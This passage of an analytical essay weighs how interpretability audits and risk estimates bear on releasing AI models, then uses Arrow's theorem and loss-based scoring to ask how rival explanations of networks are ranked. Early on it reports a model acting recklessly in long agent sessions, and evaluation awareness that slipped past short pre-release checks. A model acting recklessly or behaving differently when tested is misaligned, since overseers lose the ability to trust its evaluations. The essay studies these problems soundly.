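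Anthropic's published conclusions include no probability or threshold. Anthropic also claims only that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is small, which is a weaker claim than "the model is aligned". It called this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview and, in September 2026, "low" for Opus 5.5. A reader cannot tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and the table shows that this difference could decide whether release is justified. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low, but he describes Anthropic's judgements about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold as "ultimately a function of vibes", even if they mostly lead to good decisions.

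### Whether interpretability can support the decision

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted researchers to be able to examine a model much as doctors use a brain scan, and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Meeting that goal would not always be enough to justify releasing a model. With the starting probability of 0.9 used above, an audit that catches 90% of misaligned models justifies release only if R is less than 90 times W.

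Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability tools make too many errors to show with high confidence that a model is not deceptive, and that researchers cannot easily tell what they have missed. He still thinks interpretability is valuable as one of several layers of defence, because other methods have serious weaknesses too.

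Several imperfect methods can together provide strong evidence if they fail independently. Three methods that each miss 20% of misaligned models would then together miss only 0.8%. But Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows how methods can fail together. Before Anthropic allowed wide internal use of an early version, teams ran about a dozen kinds of checks in 24 hours, including an audit that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The teams found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

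The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic explained that the checks had included too few of the long agent sessions where these behaviours occurred, and that many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in the available transcripts. Adding another interpretability tool to the same short sessions would probably not have helped much. Anthropic still found no sign that the model was pursuing a hidden goal, and concluded that the model had been trying to complete users' tasks by reckless means.

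Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators should be able to read a model's internal activity, and to suppress the model's awareness of being tested if the developer does so in its own tests. Without this access, evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about the most serious risks. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it runs such evaluations, but the request seems reasonable. A customer or regulator currently has to take the results of Anthropic's suppression experiments largely on trust.

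Apollo also argues that training suppresses signs of a problem less easily in a model's internal activity than in its output. This claim is more plausible if developers don't train models against their interpretability tools. Anthropic reports that it never used feature activations directly as a training signal for Mythos Preview, though it sometimes fixed training problems that these features had revealed.

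Better access would not settle how far a finding applies beyond the situations researchers studied. For example, alignment training might change a model's behaviour only in some contexts. Researchers could then correctly identify the mechanism that makes the model honest in conversations, even though the model does not use it during a long coding task. To support release, an explanation would have to cover both how the mechanism works and what activates it.

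## Whether one number can rank explanations

Choosing between explanations would be easier if a formula could combine each one's merits into a single number. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed many such formulas, but most require the user to choose a setting, such as the degree of caution in Levi's rule. Perhaps nobody has found the right setting yet, or there isn't one.

### Kuhn's claim and Okasha's theorem

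Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote in 1969 that scientists have no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories. In a 1977 essay he listed five shared criteria: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He saw two obstacles to turning these into an algorithm. First, the criteria are ambiguous. Copernicus's astronomy was mathematically simpler than Ptolemy's, for example, but predicting a planet's position took just as much work. Second, scientists who agree on the criteria may still weigh them differently without being irrational.

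Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that the problem of ambiguous criteria reduces to the problem of weighing them. We can split simplicity, for example, into economical mathematics and easy calculation. Neither is ambiguous, but we then have one more criterion to weigh. We can likewise split faithfulness into the share of swaps an explanation predicts and the share of a model's performance that a circuit preserves.

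Kuhn thought that there were too many acceptable algorithms. Okasha points out that there may be none, because of a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Arrow looked for a rule that turns the voters' rankings of some options into one ranking for society. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories. If we rank explanations by coverage (the share of inputs they apply to) and faithfulness, there are two voters, and Arrow's conditions are as follows:

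| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule produces a ranking however the two criteria order the explanations |
| Weak Pareto | An explanation that is better on both criteria ranks higher |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of two explanations depends only on how the criteria order those two |
| Non-dictatorship | Neither criterion always decides the ranking |

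With three or more explanations, no rule can meet all four conditions. For two criteria, the proof is short:

1. Suppose X covers more than Y, Y is more faithful than X, and the rule ranks X first. By independence, it must rank X first whenever the criteria disagree about X and Y in this way.
2. Add an explanation Z that covers less than Y and is less faithful than Y but more faithful than X. Y is better than Z on both criteria, so the rule ranks Y above Z. It therefore also ranks X above Z.
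3. X covers more than Z, and Z is more faithful than X. By independence, the rule must rank X above Z whenever this is so, whatever happens to Y.
4. Repeating the argument with other explanations shows that coverage wins every disagreement, which makes it a dictator.

If the rule ranks Y first in step 1, faithfulness becomes the dictator. The rule can't rank X and Y equal either, because similar steps would then lead to contradictory rankings of X and Z.

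### What the conditions mean for explanations

Suppose researchers have three explanations of the same network and measure each one's faithfulness as the share of tests it passes on the inputs it covers.

| Explanation | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Weak Pareto is reasonable only if the criteria include everything that matters. In the addition network, for instance, "this layer still holds x" can score better on both criteria than the more informative "this layer holds x + y".

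Some people may be willing to give up non-dictatorship. A cautious developer could rank explanations by faithfulness and use coverage only to break ties. But an explanation that covers ten inputs and passes every test would then rank above one that covers all 1,000 inputs and fails one test in a million. Okasha objects to a similar rule for scientific theories because data contain noise. Under this rule, a difference of one thousandth in measured faithfulness would decide the ranking, even though it may be luck.

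Independence rules out some natural ways of scoring. Suppose a researcher rescales coverage and faithfulness so that the best explanation on the list gets 1 and the worst gets 0 on each, then sums the two. A and C each score 1.0, and B scores 0.9. If the trivial model, with a coverage of 0 and a faithfulness of 1, joins the list, C rises to 1.6 and B to 1.2, while A stays at 1.0. B now ranks above A, although neither has changed.

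But Arrow's version of independence also forbids a rule from considering how much more faithful one explanation is than another, even though that would be sensible. The rule can consider only which one is more faithful, so it must rank A against C the same way whether A passes 80% of its tests or 99.9%.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two explanations, but researchers often have more. Pîslar and colleagues, for example, compared seven accounts of each layer. The proof above also fails if researchers first discard every explanation that another one beats on both coverage and faithfulness, because it needs such an explanation. If there are no ties, the two criteria then always rank the remaining explanations in opposite orders. But only three rules use just these orders, satisfy independence and don't favour particular explanations. One always follows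 coverage, one always follows faithfulness, and one ranks all the explanations equally.

*On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha, 2015) discusses a different restriction, which Michael Morreau proposed. Morreau argued that a theory's simplicity is fixed. Different data could have made Ptolemy's theory more accurate than Copernicus's, but not simpler, so a rule for ranking theories doesn't have to handle a case where Ptolemy's is simpler. Coverage seems fixed in the same way. The narrow account of the adder applies to 100 inputs however the network works, but its faithfulness depends on the network.

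Okasha accepts Morreau's point about simplicity but replies that Arrow's result holds for many restricted domains too. John Weymark has since shown that it does not hold for this one, at least with two criteria and no ties. But among any three options, one criterion alone still determines the ranking of at least one pair. With options A, B and C, for example, a rule can meet the remaining conditions by always putting A first, whatever the test results, and ranking B and C by faithfulness, but nobody would want to use it.

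Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, which is to give the rule more than the order in which each criterion ranks the explanations. Along with the sizes of the gaps on each criterion, the rule needs some way to compare points on one criterion with points on another. Stegenga (2015) shows why in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, using an example in which people take the place of criteria. Alexa and Beth are choosing where to go on holiday. Alexa gives France 1 point and Germany 3, and Beth gives France 2 and Germany 1. Germany wins by 4 to 3, but if one of Beth's points is worth three of Alexa's, France wins by 7 to 6.

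Stegenga thinks theories rarely allow such comparisons. Statisticians can count a model's adjustable numbers, but biologists had nothing similar to count when they debated in the 1940s whether genes consist of protein or DNA. Okasha agrees that Sen's solution works only in some cases, but denies that the criteria have to share a scale. If each measure has a natural zero and no negative values, we can compare percentage changes, such as a 20% loss in coverage and a 10% gain in faithfulness when moving from A to B. That is enough to avoid the impossibility result.

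Coverage and faithfulness can be measured as percentages, but we may only be able to rank explanations on other merits, such as how easy they are to understand. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* suggests grading theories on every criterion in the same words, and Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, also works with grades. Someone still has to decide, however, whether 60% coverage and 80% faithfulness both count as "good".

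Even when Sen's solution works, it leads back to Kuhn's problem. Okasha shows that Bayesian reasoning and Akaike's criterion both avoid Arrow's result because they use numbers rather than rankings, but many other rules avoid it too. The first two each come with an argument that they are right, but nobody has a comparable argument for a particular way of combining coverage with faithfulness.

### Weighted sums and the choice of scale

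The most obvious way to combine coverage and faithfulness is a weighted average. With equal weights, A scores 0.90, B 0.84 and C 0.80, so A ranks first. C ranks first if coverage gets less than a third of the weight. B can't rank first under any weighting. A and C average 0.80 on coverage, the same as B, and 0.90 on faithfulness, compared with B's 0.88, so at least one of them always scores at least as high as B.

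Yet only B of the three suits a researcher who needs at least 75% coverage and 85% faithfulness. Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum faithfulness and then look for the most coverage, and they would also choose B if the minimum were 85%.

The winner also depends on the scale used to measure faithfulness. Someone worried about rare failures may think that going from 99% to 99.9% is as great an improvement as going from 90% to 99%, because both cut the error rate to a tenth. This person would measure faithfulness by the negative logarithm of the error rate. C has made no errors, so its score is infinite, and it ties with the trivial model and beats A and B at any positive weight on faithfulness.

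To avoid infinite scores, the researcher could use the highest error rate consistent with the test results. If C has passed 1,000 independent tests, that rate is about 0.003 at 95% confidence. With base-10 logarithms and equal weights, C then scores 1.56, B 0.86 and A 0.85.

Both scales put the three explanations in the same order of faithfulness, but they give different relative sizes for the steps from 0.80 to 0.88 and from 0.88 to 1.00. Under Okasha's classification, a share of tests is an absolute measure because rescaling it would lose information, but that doesn't make equal steps in the share equally valuable.

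### Reporting every undominated explanation

A researcher can report A, B and C instead of ranking them, and leave out only explanations that are dominated by another. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Dominance depends only on how the explanations rank on each measure, so it doesn't matter whether the researcher measures faithfulness by the share of tests passed or by the logarithm of the error rate.

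Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, base an account of guessing on this idea and do without a utility function. A guess is permissible if no other guess dominates it in probability and specificity. In their example, five horses have chances of 40%, 30%, 25%, 4% and 1%. Someone could name any combination of horses, which gives 31 possible guesses, but only five are permissible:

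| Guess | Probability |
|---|---|
| The favourite | 40% |
| The top two | 70% |
| The top three | 95% |
| The top four | 99% |
| All five | 100% |

Linnemann and Azhar do not say which of these is best, because how much probability is too much to give up depends on some outside value, such as profit, which they think varies with the guesser and the context. Naming three horses may seem a natural compromise, since dropping the fourth lowers the probability of being right by only 4 percentage points, while dropping the third lowers it by another 25. Their account also permits guesses that a scalar rule never selects. In the race with chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, they allow someone to name the top two horses, a guess that Skipper's formula never ranks first. The same is true of B among the three explanations.

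Removing a horse from a guess about which horses might win a race makes the guess more specific but never more probable. A bolder explanation, however, can match a cautious one in faithfulness simply because the tests don't check its additional claims. In GPT-2 small, for example, the 13-head circuit is bolder than the three-head one and recovers slightly more of the lost lead, so it would rank higher on both boldness and faithfulness.

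Reporting undominated explanations also becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If 100 explanations had unrelated scores, about 5 would be undominated on two measures, about 44 on five measures, and nearly all on 14.

### Fourteen explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* lists 14 criteria for comparing explanations of networks, drawn from Bayesian philosophy, Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel's view that explanations appeal to general laws. The paper grades four interpretability methods as good, moderate or poor on each criterion. It finds that most of the methods neglect general laws and rarely use the same building blocks to explain several behaviours.

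The paper doesn't add up the grades, and one of its examples shows why that would be a mistake. A complete record of a network's arithmetic on an input is accurate, precise, consistent and testable, and by the paper's assessment it meets seven of the 14 criteria. The paper still rejects it as a good explanation because it isn't simple. The paper treats simplicity as one of the three most important virtues, along with success on new data and being hard to vary. It also allows researchers with different goals to weigh the virtues differently, which is close to Kuhn's position.

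Deutsch argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever evidence comes in. The paper turns this into a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If we measure both terms in bits, an edit that adds 10 bits of complexity has to make the data more than 1,024 times as probable. This is a scalar rule of the same kind as description length, and it likewise depends on how we measure complexity.

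The formula also compares an explanation only with its close neighbours, so a poor explanation can pass. In ARC's example of a circuit that always outputs TRUE, the score is the negative of the total surprise. It rises from −107.25 to −107.17 with the second observation and to −23 with the third. If the second observation had been 0.1 bits more surprising, adding it would have lowered the score. A researcher who could add only one observation at a time, in that order, would then have judged the first explanation hard to vary, even though adding the third observation as well would have led to a much better one.

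### Two proposals from November 2026

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the framework of virtues "largely conceptual" and propose more concrete measurements. They want researchers to evaluate interpretability methods in five respects:

- whether the importance a method assigns to parts of a network matches what happens when someone changes those parts
- how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for
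- whether the findings stay the same with a different random seed, setting or wording
- whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether the explanation helps people predict or fix what the model does

They recommend reporting all five metrics, not just the favourable ones, and comparing the results with simple baselines. This makes it harder to hide a weakness behind one good score. But they give no rule for choosing between two methods with different strengths, and they acknowledge that their metrics and thresholds are not the only valid choices. Behavioural coverage, for instance, is the share of inputs on which changing the identified parts has at least a minimum effect, which the researcher has to set.

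Some of the metrics would also be awkward to combine. One measures how much of a behaviour returns when researchers copy internal values into another run, and it can fall below 0 or rise far above 1. The argument from percentage changes applies only to measures that are never negative, so it would not cover this one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several kinds of claim instead of scoring explanations. Researchers easily confuse the claims that a network contains some information, that it uses the information, that a component has a particular role, and that the components depend on each other in a particular way. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the result also depends on how researchers measure.

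An experiment on mice illustrates the last kind of claim. Before a mouse moves, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone would not have shown this.

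Hu and colleagues present their principles as questions to return to, not as a checklist. This approach suits interpretability better than a weighted sum, because strong evidence that a network contains some information can't make up for missing evidence that the network uses it. But the principles don't help someone choose between A, B and C if all three have passed the relevant kinds of test.

### A score from stated losses

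The best argument for ranking explanations by a single number is that we can compare coverage and faithfulness if we know how each affects a decision. Suppose someone uses an explanation to answer 1,000 questions about a network, and it is as reliable on them as it was in tests.

| Explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| B | 704 | 96 | 200 |
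| C | 600 | 0 | 400 |

If a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −L, an explanation's value is the number of right answers it gives minus L times the number of wrong ones. L has the same role as the weight on errors in Cevolani's measure of truthlikeness.

| L | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 780 | 694 | 600 |
| 1 | 600 | 608 | 600 |
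| 4 | 0 | 320 | 600 |

A is best if L is below about 0.92, C is best if L is above about 1.08, and B is best in between. Using A for half of the questions and C for the other half would, on average, answer 800 of every 1,000 and get 100 wrong, while B answers the same number and gets 96 wrong. A weighted sum of coverage and faithfulness still never picks B, because it doesn't account for low faithfulness doing more damage in an explanation that covers more inputs.

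Decision theorists have shown more generally that anyone whose preferences between risky options meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some number. A person with a definite decision to make therefore has good reason to rank explanations on a single scale. Kuhn could accept this, because the scale depends on that person's losses and so isn't neutral.

The calculation also assumes that losses add up and that errors are equally harmful wherever they occur. Neither assumption holds if a single error could be catastrophic, so average faithfulness is not enough to decide whether to release a model.

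### When users have different losses

Suppose an engineer and an auditor both want to use one of the three explanations. The engineer is looking for bugs and can check each answer easily, so L is 0.1. The auditor can't check the answers, so L is 4 for the auditor. The engineer should use A and the auditor should use C.

To give the engineer and the auditor a single ranking, someone would have to compare a gain for one with a loss for the other. This is Arrow's original problem, with people as the voters. Suppose a right answer is worth the same to everyone, and we add up the values for one auditor and some number of engineers like this one. Then, on the same evidence about the network, C is best with one or two engineers, B with three, and A with four or more.

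Researchers usually don't need a single ranking, because they can publish several explanations and each user can choose a different one. Publishing the results for each input as well as the averages would be most useful. Suppose explanation D has a coverage of 0.70 and a faithfulness of 0.85, and B dominates it. A report that listed only undominated explanations would leave D out. But if D is right about every input on which the model could delete files, and B is not, an auditor concerned about deleted files should prefer D.

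A developer that decides to release a model makes one choice for everyone. If it justifies the release with a single score, it should therefore publish the losses it assumed along with the test results, so that others can recalculate the score with their own figures.
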